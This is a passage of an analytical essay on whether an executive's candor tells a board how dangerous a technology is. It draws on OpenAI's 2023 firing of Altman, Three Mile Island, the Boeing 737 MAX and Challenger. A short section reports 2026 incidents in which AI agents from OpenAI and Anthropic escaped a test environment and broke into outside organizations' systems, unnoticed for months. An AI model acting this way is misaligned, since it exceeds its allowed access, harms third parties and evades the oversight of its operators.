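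The directors had learned about the GPT-4 features, the India test and the launch of ChatGPT from sources other than the memo, so the "pattern of behavior" that Toner described at the trial wasn't based on the memo alone. Some of these incidents were weak evidence of dishonesty, but Murati wasn't the source for all of them.

Some of the complaints against Altman also sound like descriptions of someone who hates conflict. TechCrunch reports that Murati and Sutskever complained about his "conflict-averse" management before the firing. Murati testified that after his return he still told people what they wanted to hear, and that he put off controversial decisions or didn't make them.

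According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman didn't take a firm position. Sutskever testified that he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, which he thought Altman should have refused. This is a complaint about indecision, but Sutskever put it in a section called "Pitting People Against Each Other", after accusing Altman of lying on the memo's first page. A director reading quickly could easily have counted it as more evidence that Altman was dishonest.

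Directors may be able to tell a forgetful executive, a conflict avoider and a deceiver apart by the pattern of their errors. A forgetful executive will sometimes make errors that hurt his own interests, such as telling the board that a completed review is unfinished. A conflict avoider will mostly say things that please whoever he is talking to, even when this causes him trouble later. A deceiver's errors should mostly help him get what he wants. Directors would need many examples to see such a pattern, and a conflict avoider can still look much like a deceiver, because avoiding an argument may be what he wants. The executive's reaction to being corrected may help more, because if he learns that he has given the board a wrong account and doesn't put it right, he can no longer blame his memory.

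Bond and DePaulo argue that most people treat their own lies as minor and practical but take someone else's lie as proof of bad character. Yet research on everyday lying suggests that people tell about two lies a day on average, so a director who catches a chief executive in one hasn't shown that he lies more than she does. She would do better to consider what he lied about, since falsely telling a board that a safety panel approved something is more serious than falsely telling a colleague that his presentation was excellent.

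Most of these errors could lead directors to condemn an honest executive. Directors could also trust a dishonest one because they never think to ask about what he is hiding. Toner told the jury she wasn't surprised that nobody had told her about the launch of ChatGPT, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Directors who get used to being uninformed can stop noticing it. She said the episode led her to believe that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board with its oversight. Her suspicion was reasonable, though she was inferring his motives from his silence.

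An executive may also be silent because he doesn't know. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organizations during internal tests. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, this had gone unnoticed for months. During those months, even a candid chief executive couldn't have told his board. Directors who later learned of such an incident could easily mistake his ignorance for concealment, especially if they already distrusted him.

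### Misleading a board with true statements

An executive who knows that directors check claims about process can mislead them without saying anything false. Suppose he tells the board that the company's safety panel approved a new model in March, that outside testers had access to it before the release, that none of them reported a critical failure, and that the company has acted on every recommendation in the testers' written report.

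A conscientious director checks all four statements and finds them true. But after the panel approved the model, engineers gave it the ability to run programs on other computers, and the panel hasn't looked at it since. The outside testers had the model for two days, and the company had asked them to look only for offensive language. They raised a more serious worry by phone because their contract limited the written report to that topic.

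Her checking has made things worse in one respect. She might have had some doubts about the executive before she looked at the documents, but now that she has verified four of his statements, she will probably trust him more the next time he reports to the board. He isn't candid, but a director who only compares his statements with the records will find them all accurate.

The GPT-4 allegation shows how similar a lie and this kind of omission can be. In Hagey's account, the panel had approved only one of the three enhancements. If Altman had mentioned only that one, the documents would have matched what he said, and the directors would have known no more about the other two.

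The director in the example could have protected herself by asking a few more questions that don't require technical training. She could have asked whether anyone had changed the model since March, how long the outside testers had it, what the company had told them to look for, and whether any of them had concerns that weren't in the report. She could also have asked the testers the same questions. If she then learned that the model could now run programs on other computers, she would need an expert to tell her how much that mattered. But she would know that the executive had left it out, and she could ask him why.

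## Does an executive's honesty tell a board how dangerous the technology is?

An executive's honesty is weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Directors who catch him in a lie should worry somewhat more about the technology, but finding him honest should reassure them very little, because he can only tell them about dangers he has recognized. Past disasters in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight mostly fit this pattern, and so does the behavior of AI companies in 2026.

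### The four combinations

Candor works as a proxy for danger in two of the four combinations of candor and risk. If an executive is candid and the technology his company is about to release is low risk, the directors trust him and nothing goes wrong. If he isn't candid and the technology is high risk, their distrust helps them find a real danger. But the directors will see a danger that isn't there if he is dishonest and the technology is low risk, and they will miss a real one if he is honest and the technology is high risk.

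How often directors would make each mistake depends on how much more common dishonesty is in more dangerous projects. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 projects are high risk, and that executives lack candor in 30% of the high-risk projects and 15% of the others.

| | High-risk projects | Low-risk projects | Chance that the project is high risk |
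|---|---|---|---|
| Candid executive | 70 | 765 | 8.4% |
| Uncandid executive | 30 | 135 | 18% |

Directors who discover that their executive lacks candor should worry more, because the chance that his project is high risk rises from 10% to 18%. But if they treated his dishonesty as proof of high risk, they would be wrong in 135 of 165 cases. Finding that he is candid should change their estimate even less, because the chance falls only from 10% to 8.4%, and candid executives run 70 of the 100 high-risk projects.

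Even if the link between candor and risk were much stronger, a board that judged risk by candor would make many mistakes. If executives lacked candor in 60% of the high-risk projects, a project with an uncandid executive would have about a 31% chance of being high-risk, so most of the projects the board flagged would not be. The board would also miss the 40% of high-risk projects run by candid executives.

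A false alarm may lose a company some time, or a chief executive whom the board might have had good reason to fire anyway, but a missed hazard may kill people. Directors who fear a catastrophe should therefore be most careful when their executive seems honest, even though they are least likely to ask him hard questions then.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Harold Hartman, who had worked in its control room, later alleged that operators had faked the results of a safety test for months before the accident.

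The test measured how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. The plant's license allowed leaks of up to 10 gallons a minute from identified sources but only one gallon a minute from unidentified ones. Thomas Martin, an investigator for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported in *Hartman Allegation Investigation Summary* (1983) that operators routinely threw away the records of failed tests. Some also added hydrogen to a tank whose water level was used to calculate the leak. The gas changed the level reading and could make the leak look smaller, especially if they added it near the end of the test. At least 11 times in just over six months, someone added water to the tank without entering it in the computer, and a test that should have failed came out as a pass.

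Leakage from unidentified sources exceeded the limit of one gallon a minute in late December 1978 and again from early March until the accident, although the records showed it within the limit. The operators may not have thought they were hiding much, because the computer program was full of errors and often showed a failure regardless of the real leak, and neither they nor their supervisors believed its results.

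Anyone who caught the operators faking the tests would have learned about the leak, but probably not about the main cause of the accident, a relief valve that stuck open without the operators recognizing it. Martin found that most of the leakage identified earlier came from different valves. But the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the leaks had accustomed operators to high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve, so they discounted a sign that it was open. If the company had taken the leak seriously, its operators might have understood the accident sooner.

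A board that tested only its top executive's honesty might have missed even the leak. Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the tests in February 1984 and did not contest the others. It paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency preparedness nearby, according to ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*. By then a sister company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over the plant. The prosecutor told the court that the evidence did not indicate that any of GPU Nuclear's directors or officers had taken part in the falsification or known about it. Those directors and officers included Herman Dieckamp, the parent company's president at the time of the accident. If the prosecutor was right, Dieckamp could have answered every question from his board honestly and never mentioned the faked tests.

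The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had to decide whether the company could restart the plant's other, undamaged reactor, which had been shut down for refueling when the accident happened. In its *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the NRC said it had to consider the company's character, which it defined partly as "candor, truthfulness, willingness to abide by regulatory requirements". But integrity was only one of several questions, and over 155 days of hearings the NRC's licensing board also examined the equipment, the operators' training, the emergency plans and the company's technical competence.

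The commissioners responded to the faked tests by asking who would run the reactor. Judge Stapleton (1985) explained in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* that they first considered whether the people probably responsible still held important jobs there. If not, they would consider whether the new staff, organization and procedures made a repeat unlikely. Eight of GPU Nuclear's 12 senior officers had joined the group after the accident, and three of the other four had never been connected with Metropolitan Edison. The training staff had grown from seven people to 55. The commissioners also barred most people who had operated the damaged reactor from responsible jobs at the other one.

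The NRC commissioners allowed the reactor to restart in May 1985, before the licensing board had decided whether Dieckamp had misled a congressman in a message about the accident. They concluded that this open question about his truthfulness did not raise safety concerns serious enough to keep the reactor shut. The appeals court upheld their decision under a standard that gave the NRC a lot of leeway.

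That was a strong endorsement of separating honesty from danger, and not everyone accepted it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own staff wrote that if it had known about the pattern of misconduct earlier, it would likely have found that the company had not met the safety standard. A critic complained in a submission in the commission's files that the commissioners had "never been prepared to seriously consider that 'no' is an option". The reactor ran until 2019 without a comparable accident. One reactor can't prove the commissioners right, but the danger that earlier lies about safety tests at the same plant might have suggested did not appear under the new management.

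### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. According to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, a faulty sensor reading set off the software, and the pilots could not regain control.

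In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived a group at the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. The group used incomplete and inaccurate information to decide how much new training pilots would need. Prosecutors estimated that Boeing had saved $243.6 million by avoiding full simulator training. American Machinist reported that David Burns, a senior official at the department, said Boeing's employees had chosen "profit over candor".

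Boeing's admission did not settle whether either pilot was guilty. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud. In 2016, after seeing how MCAS behaved in a simulator, Forkner had told a colleague in a message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he did so unknowingly, his statements were false but sincere, and he began to lack candor only when he learned the truth and did not tell the regulators.

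If the FAA's training group had known more about MCAS, airlines might have taught their pilots how to deal with it, and the crashes might not have happened. It is less clear that candor would have exposed the flaw in the software. Prosecutors found that other Boeing employees had told a different FAA group, which was responsible for deciding whether the plane was safe to fly, that MCAS would operate in a wider range of conditions than originally planned. The FAA approved the plane, and the software relied on a single sensor until Boeing redesigned it after the second crash. Honest disclosure of an important fact to technically trained officials did not reveal the hazard, though they may not have been told everything they needed to know.

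Prosecutors found that Boeing's senior management had not facilitated the deception of the FAA, so directors who tested the chief executive's honesty before the first crash might have learned nothing about it. After that crash, according to shareholders who later sued the directors, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, repeatedly told the board that the plane was safe and blamed pilots and maintenance crews. In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the shareholders to pursue a claim that the directors had failed to oversee one of the company's core risks (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing*, 2021). Under that theory, the directors could be at fault even if Muilenburg had believed everything he told them.

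The months between the crashes are the best evidence in any of these cases that an executive's honesty can be a proxy for danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in 2022 that Muilenburg had assured the public the plane was safe after he knew that MCAS posed a continuing safety problem. He paid $1 million to settle without admitting or denying the charge. If the SEC was right, a director who learned that winter that Muilenburg's public statements did not match what the company knew would also have learned of the hazard before the second crash. Checking his honesty could have revealed the danger because Boeing's own staff understood it by then.

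### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The rings sealed poorly in the cold, and it was an unusually cold morning in Florida.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to approve the launch. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings in the booster joints. Each time, engineers analyzed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and certified the risk as acceptable. Similar damage then alarmed them less because they had seen it before. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". She found that the people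 involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed what they said in its reviews, even though they were wrong about the joint.

If NASA's leaders had judged safety by whether their staff were honest, they would have been reassured for more than four years. They could have checked whether the reviews took place, whether the engineers reported the damage and whether the managers believed their conclusions, and the answer would usually have been yes.

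The night before the Challenger launch is a harder case. Engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their patchy evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster for the president, found that the senior officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original recommendation and had acted on incomplete and sometimes misleading information.

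Vaughan thought the managers who failed to pass on the objection were following the normal reporting rules. That may clear them of lying, but not of a lack of candor. A senior official could have discovered the objection that night by asking whether anyone had recommended a delay. He would still have had to decide which engineers were right, but knowing that the rocket's own makers wanted to wait, he could have postponed the launch until a warmer day without being sure about the O-rings.

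People at NASA could also sincerely hold very different estimates of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A manager who quoted the lower figure to Congress might have been completely honest.

### Why disasters can't provide a rate

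These cases can illustrate how an executive's honesty may not match the danger of the technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They are famous because something terrible happened, so all three belong in the high-risk column of the table. To estimate how often dishonesty gives a false alarm, someone would have to count the executives who lied about safety at companies where the danger was low. That would be hard, because few of those cases will ever get a major public investigation.

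The cases may also exaggerate how often dishonesty comes before a disaster, because investigators look much harder for lies after an accident than at a company where nothing has gone wrong. If a fifth of all power plants had fudged their leak tests in the 1970s, finding fudged tests at the one that melted down would be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about what caused the meltdown.

Finance researchers have dealt with part of this problem by comparing companies accused of misconduct with similar ones that weren't. In a 2015 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith studied how chief executives and finance chiefs behaved outside work. They found that those with a record of breaking the law, which could include traffic offenses, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Owning expensive cars, boats or homes did not predict that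 a chief executive would commit fraud himself. But under chief executives who owned them, other insiders became more likely to commit fraud, and the company became more likely to make serious accounting errors by accident.

The finding about accidental errors matters most here because it suggests that an executive's character can be connected with how carefully other people at the company work, even when nobody is lying. Still, getting a speeding ticket or owning a yacht isn't lying. In another paper published that year, Lee Biggerstaff, David Cicero and Andy Puckett studied chief executives who had gained from secretly backdated stock options, which is closer to dishonesty toward a board. Their companies were more likely to overstate earnings.

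Both papers are about money, so applying them to safety takes some guesswork. Researchers can count accounting errors because they come to light fairly often. A link between an executive's conduct and his company's errors doesn't prove that he caused them, since a careless board might both hire a reckless executive and neglect the company's controls.

Even so, they give some support to a reasonable defense of using an executive's honesty as a proxy for risk. An executive who lies about whether a safety review took place may not think reviews are important. If his staff can see that, they may do the next one badly. The lie would then be a sign of weak safety practice throughout the company, including where nobody has lied.

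Three Mile Island fits this reply fairly well. Besides the faked tests, Martin found that managers knew about some of the errors in the leak calculations and did not fix them in time. They also did not properly review the procedures for testing the emergency pumps, or make clear to everyone that following the license was a condition of employment. The Department of Justice later concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement, partly by failing to connect its ethics program closely enough with its safety and quality programs.

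But Martin's investigation also shows why the reply shouldn't be taken too far. Hartman had alleged that engineers also manipulated the emergency pump tests by changing the acceptable values whenever a pump failed. Martin found no evidence of tampering. The paperwork was poor, but when pumps failed, engineers had analyzed the results properly, and any changes met the rules. The plant was faking one safety test while handling failures in another correctly. A director who finds a lie about one safety process has good reason to inspect the others, but she can't assume she will find lies there too.

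The reply is also stronger when many people have been dishonest than when one executive has. If dozens of operators and supervisors put up with fake tests, that is direct evidence about how the plant works, but a chief executive who exaggerates to his directors may still have careful engineers he never talks to.

### Candor and danger at AI companies

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

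OpenAI also published a technical report about an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be confined to a test environment. Altman called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and argued for more transparency about serious accidents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations.

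The companies were open about serious danger, and their openness was useful because of what they disclosed. It would have been strange for a director to learn that the company's software had hacked another business and feel reassured because the company had been candid about it.

The companies' candor in 2026 also had limits. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI would have had difficulty staying silent for long. Anthropic disclosed two weeks after Hugging Face, when journalists and regulators were already asking about runaway AI agents. Both companies deserve credit for publishing details that embarrassed them, but it is hard to know what they would have published if no victim had spoken first.

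The Critical rating, too, is only partly an admission against interest, because a company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good. The rating describes what Astra could do without safeguards, so the danger of the version OpenAI released depended on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's frankness about the model's abilities can't settle whether those safeguards were adequate.

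OpenAI was less forthcoming with the Australian government. It delayed telling the government about an intrusion into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. A company might delay because it is hiding an incident or because its staff are still trying to understand it. To tell which, a director would need to know when OpenAI's staff first understood the intrusion and when they told the Australians. If those dates are far apart, OpenAI was candid with the public about one incident but not with a government about another in the same year. Whether a chief executive is "candid" may therefore be too general a question for a director to ask. Altman may be open about hacking tests, which the whole industry is discussing, but slower to share news that could anger a government.

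OpenAI's history gives another reason to doubt that an executive's candor shows how dangerous the technology is. The alleged misstatements of 2022 and 2023 concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were far less capable than Astra. If the allegations are true, the board was dealing with an uncandid executive and, as far as anyone has shown, fairly low risk. In 2026, with Altman still chief executive, OpenAI was disclosing much more, about models it considered much more dangerous. The comparison is rough, because telling the public about an incident isn't the same as briefing a board, and Altman denies that he was dishonest. But on his critics' version of events, a director who judged OpenAI's models by Altman's candor would have been more worried about GPT-4 than about Astra.

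### What happens when executives know they are judged on candor

An executive who knows that his directors are judging his candor will want to look candid, which is easier than being candid. He can tell them about a dozen small problems he has already solved and leave out a large one he hasn't. The directors may trust him more after each disclosure. They would do better to ask whether he has ever told them something that made it harder for him to get what he wanted.

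Metropolitan Edison made a disclosure of this sort five months before the accident. In October 1978 an NRC inspector found the record of a failed leak test that nobody had thrown away. The company reported that same day that the leak had exceeded the limit, at one point reaching 2.6 gallons a minute. It said that employees had misinterpreted the rules, and it promised to instruct them properly. According to its records, it had done so by 5 March 1979. But the operators Martin interviewed denied that anyone had told them to keep failed tests or to act immediately on a high leak rate. A regulator who judged the company by its report would have seen a prompt admission, a plausible explanation and a plan to do better, even though the discarding and faking of tests continued.

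Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A company might do that partly for show, but it still gives up time that its competitors can use, and a director can check whether the training stopped.

Punishing bad news makes candor less likely. At least two operators at Three Mile Island believed that staff threw away the results of failed tests so that NRC inspectors wouldn't see them and make the plant shut down. Others thought their supervisors expected them to keep running the test until it passed. All the supervisors Martin interviewed denied pressuring anyone. They may not have needed to, because everyone knew that a failed test could shut down the plant, and nobody trusted the test.

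Directors can create the same problem without meaning to. Suppose they would discover a concealed safety problem one time in four. An executive who cares only about his own position will hide the problem if the penalty for admitting it is just as harsh, because three times out of four he will escape punishment. To make admission the better choice for him, the penalty for hiding the problem has to be more than four times the penalty for admitting it. Dismissal is usually about the harshest penalty a board can impose, so directors who want him to come forward need to make the penalty for admitting a problem much milder than dismissal.

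Directors can't promise to forgive everything a chief executive admits. If his staff keep skipping safety reviews, he may need to go even if he reports every one on time, and knowing this gives him a reason to stop reporting them. Directors can reduce the conflict by treating the first report of a problem as routine and judging him on what he does about it. The NRC did something similar when it counted a company's corrective actions as part of its character. The NRC itself also disciplined very few people in the first years after the accident. In 1986 the plant's owners announced penalties for 17 employees, ranging from written reprimands to the loss of two weeks' pay, the Los Angeles Times reported in *TMI Cites 17 for Disaster*. Such light penalties might encourage people to admit mistakes if they were promised beforehand. But these came seven years after the accident and were for deliberate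 falsification, so they were more likely to suggest that faking a test wasn't very serious.

Judging executives by how many problems they report would mislead a board in the other direction. In a 1996 study of medication errors in hospitals, Amy Edmondson found that nursing teams with better leadership tended to record more errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them, not because they made more. A board that compared two AI companies by the number of incidents each had disclosed could easily conclude that the more honest one was more dangerous. If it then punished that company's executive, the number would probably fall the next year, and the directors wouldn't know whether the company had become safer or was just reporting less.

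## What happened when the board acted on its judgment?

Four of the board's six members judged that Altman had not been candid and fired him, but within five days the board agreed to take him back. The four could not defend their judgment to the staff, executives and investors they needed to keep OpenAI running.

### Why the directors kept their plan secret

Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the directors' discussions "disappear" was reasonable. Four of the six directors wanted Altman out, so if one of them had changed sides, the board would have split three to three. Altman had already tried to get Toner off the board, and any new directors might have supported him, so Sutskever had no reason to expect the majority to last.

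His own change of sides within three days of the announcement showed how fragile the majority was. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her evidence is secondhand, but if the reports were right, secrecy could protect the vote but only postpone Altman's campaign until after the firing.

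Secrecy also left the directors badly prepared. Toner testified that they had not let Altman or Brockman give his side, had not pulled either man's personnel file, and had taken no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury he had not known about the firing in advance. He thought a director should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News reported.

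Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to say why. He said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop. Altman has an interest in remembering the conversation this way, but Nadella also says he asked directors for details and never got a clear answer.

The directors may have had good reasons to say so little. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Publishing Murati's screenshots would probably have exposed her as a source while she was trying to hold the company together as interim chief executive. The directors might also have worried that Altman would sue them. Still, they fired him on evidence they weren't willing to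 show anyone, and they don't seem to have planned for people asking to see it.

### The staff and Microsoft respond

By Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the OpenAI team, California Insider reported. He then publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology".

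OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

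Toner's position was coherent, because a nonprofit with a duty to humanity could reasonably prefer having no company to having a dangerous one. But the directors had accused Altman only of a lack of candor. That is a good reason to replace a chief executive, but a poor reason to ask hundreds of people to accept the collapse of their company.

The executives also wanted evidence. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and staff complained in their open letter that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, so they presumably thought she would support them. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain*, trial documents show that she discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's initial decision. That is hard to reconcile with her testimony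 that she wanted him to stay, and it suggests the directors had misjudged how much she would do to support them.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had suggested it. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner confirmed that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

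The directors probably pursued a merger with Anthropic because they had no successor ready and were running out of options. The Charter's promise to help a rival close to AGI gave them some basis for it, but nobody was claiming that Anthropic was close. The talks also made the directors look worse, because anyone who suspected that the complaint about candor was a pretext could now point to a plan to hand the company to a competitor that Toner had praised at OpenAI's expense a month earlier.

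More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed the letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Sutskever was one of them. On 20 November he said he "deeply regrets" his role in the firing and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

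Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the court, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He did not say he had been wrong about Altman. The news site Sources reported that he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, but in his deposition he denied having worried about losing them that Saturday. That may be true, but the prospect of losing $4 billion would affect almost anyone's judgment.

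Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety and policy at OpenAI, also signed. She told the jury that she thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Sarkariforms reported that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to AI safety. After Altman returned, she was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

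### Why did the removal fail?

One explanation is that outsiders won't believe a charge of dishonesty based on many small incidents unless they have seen the evidence, which is hard to convey in a press release. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor. With no facts to go on, he suggested that jealousy or miscommunication might have played a role.

But the people who had seen the evidence didn't stand by the directors either. Murati had supplied much of it and Sutskever had compiled it, yet both ended up working to bring Altman back. Campbell signed for reasons unrelated to whether she believed the charge. These three weren't typical employees, and all three explained their actions long afterward, but their testimony suggests that publishing the memo would not have been enough.

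The other explanation is that any removal would have failed because employees owned valuable equity and Microsoft could hire them all. News reports at the time said that staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Microsoft also provided the computing power OpenAI needed to build its models. Toner told the jury that the concerns behind the firing "were exacerbated by relationships with investors", which suggests the directors already knew that investors had influence.

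Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed the board. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft had pressed for Altman's return and a new board. Nadella denied that Microsoft had pressured the directors to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. But he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors to serve if Altman came back. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Whatever he intended, his job offer put great pressure on the board, because it made the staff's threat to leave believable.

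Suppose an engineer would prefer OpenAI without Altman. She values her job there at 10 if most of her colleagues stay and 2 if most of them leave. If she values a job at Microsoft at 6, she should leave once she thinks the chance that most of them will leave is above 50%. Without Microsoft's offer, her next best job might be worth only 3, and she wouldn't leave unless she thought the chance was above 87.5%. The offer therefore makes a walkout much easier to start, even among people who agree with the board.

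Signing a letter is also much easier than quitting, and Campbell and Sutskever both signed to prevent a collapse. The more than 750 signatures, which Taylor has cited in Altman's defense, are therefore poor evidence of what the staff thought about his honesty and much better evidence that they expected OpenAI to fall apart without him.

A removal handled differently might still have succeeded. Employees' equity gave them a reason to want a stable company, and Altman's leadership was only one way to get that. If the directors had named a permanent successor on Friday and persuaded Nadella to support that person publicly, many employees might have decided that staying was safer. The grounds for the removal would have mattered too. If the board had published proof that Altman stole money, for example, Microsoft would have found it awkward, as a public company, to hire him.

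Boards have removed popular chief executives over honesty before. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard forced out its very successful chief executive, Mark Hurd, and said publicly that he had filed inaccurate expense reports. HP's shares fell, and Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, compared the decision to Apple's firing of Steve Jobs, but the board didn't reverse itself. Unlike OpenAI's board, HP's made a specific charge that anyone could understand. HP also had hundreds of thousands of employees, too many for a rival to hire over a weekend, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

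Microsoft's offer and the staff's fear of a collapse probably explain most of the board's defeat. The vague charge also hurt the directors, mainly because it lost them the few allies who might have prevented a panic, above all Nadella and the senior executives. The directors needed those people to believe that OpenAI could survive without Altman, even if the public was never persuaded that he was dishonest.

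### What could the directors have done first?

Sutskever came to think the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience. WIRED reported that at the trial he also criticized his colleagues for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". WilmerHale had also faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry. The directors would answer that a slower process would have warned Altman, who would then have defeated it, though that argument is much stronger against some alternatives than others.

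The directors could have asked Altman to confirm his statements in writing. Boards do this routinely, so it needn't have signaled any plan to fire him. After the meeting in December 2022, for example, a director could have emailed him, "You told us the panel has approved these three features. Is that right?" The directors would have had accurate information if he corrected himself, and if he confirmed a false statement, they would have had a single document that made sense to people who had never heard of the DSB. They had almost a year to do this. The main drawback is that written confirmation is better at exposing false statements than omissions.

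Interviewing the people named in the memo carried more risk. Kwon, Lightcap, Yoon, McGrew, Ryder and Peter Welinder, whom Sutskever had listed as a witness, might have confirmed or corrected parts of it. Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to Welinder. If each of the six independently had a 10% chance of telling Altman, there was a 47% chance that at least one would. That was a worrying risk for directors with a majority of one, but they didn't have to talk to all six. Kwon alone could have told them whether he had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the panel, and on the same assumption the risk of a leak would have been 10%. They could also have held all the interviews on the last afternoon, when a leak would have given Altman only a few hours to respond.

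The directors could have heard from Altman in the same way. They already had documents about some of his statements, so they could have asked him about three or four of those statements at the meeting where they planned to vote. An hour's notice wouldn't have given him time to organize a revolt. His answers might have changed a director's mind. If they hadn't, the board could have told Nadella and the executives that it had asked Altman about specific incidents and found his explanations unconvincing.

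The directors' argument is strongest on why they did not commission an independent inquiry before deciding. WilmerHale's investigation took three months, and nobody could have hidden one on that scale from a sitting chief executive. Employees would have had to give evidence about Altman while he controlled their careers, and he would have had three months to win over one more director. The board could have put him on leave while the lawyers worked. That might have set off the same revolt, although asking staff to wait for an investigation is easier than asking them to accept a verdict without one.

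Altman and Brockman had only two of the six votes, so Altman could have stopped such an inquiry only by persuading one of the other four to give up. But a majority that couldn't hold together through a few months of lobbying probably wouldn't have held together through the reaction to a firing either.

The directors could also have kept Altman as CEO but limited his authority. For example, they could have removed him from the board, replaced Brockman with an independent chair, and required the general counsel's written approval before any model skipped the DSB. They could have done this in one vote, giving Altman no more warning than he had of his dismissal. He might have resigned in protest and taken the staff with him. But he would have had to explain why he couldn't accept a lawyer's approval of safety exemptions, which is a less sympathetic position than that of a founder fired without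 explanation.

Limits work badly if the executive can evade them unnoticed, and someone who won't report accurately to a board may not follow its restrictions either. Still, the settlement that ended the crisis included two of these measures. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and the company agreed to an independent review. If the directors had proposed those terms on 17 November, Toner and McCauley might have kept their seats and overseen the review.

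### How strong should the evidence be?

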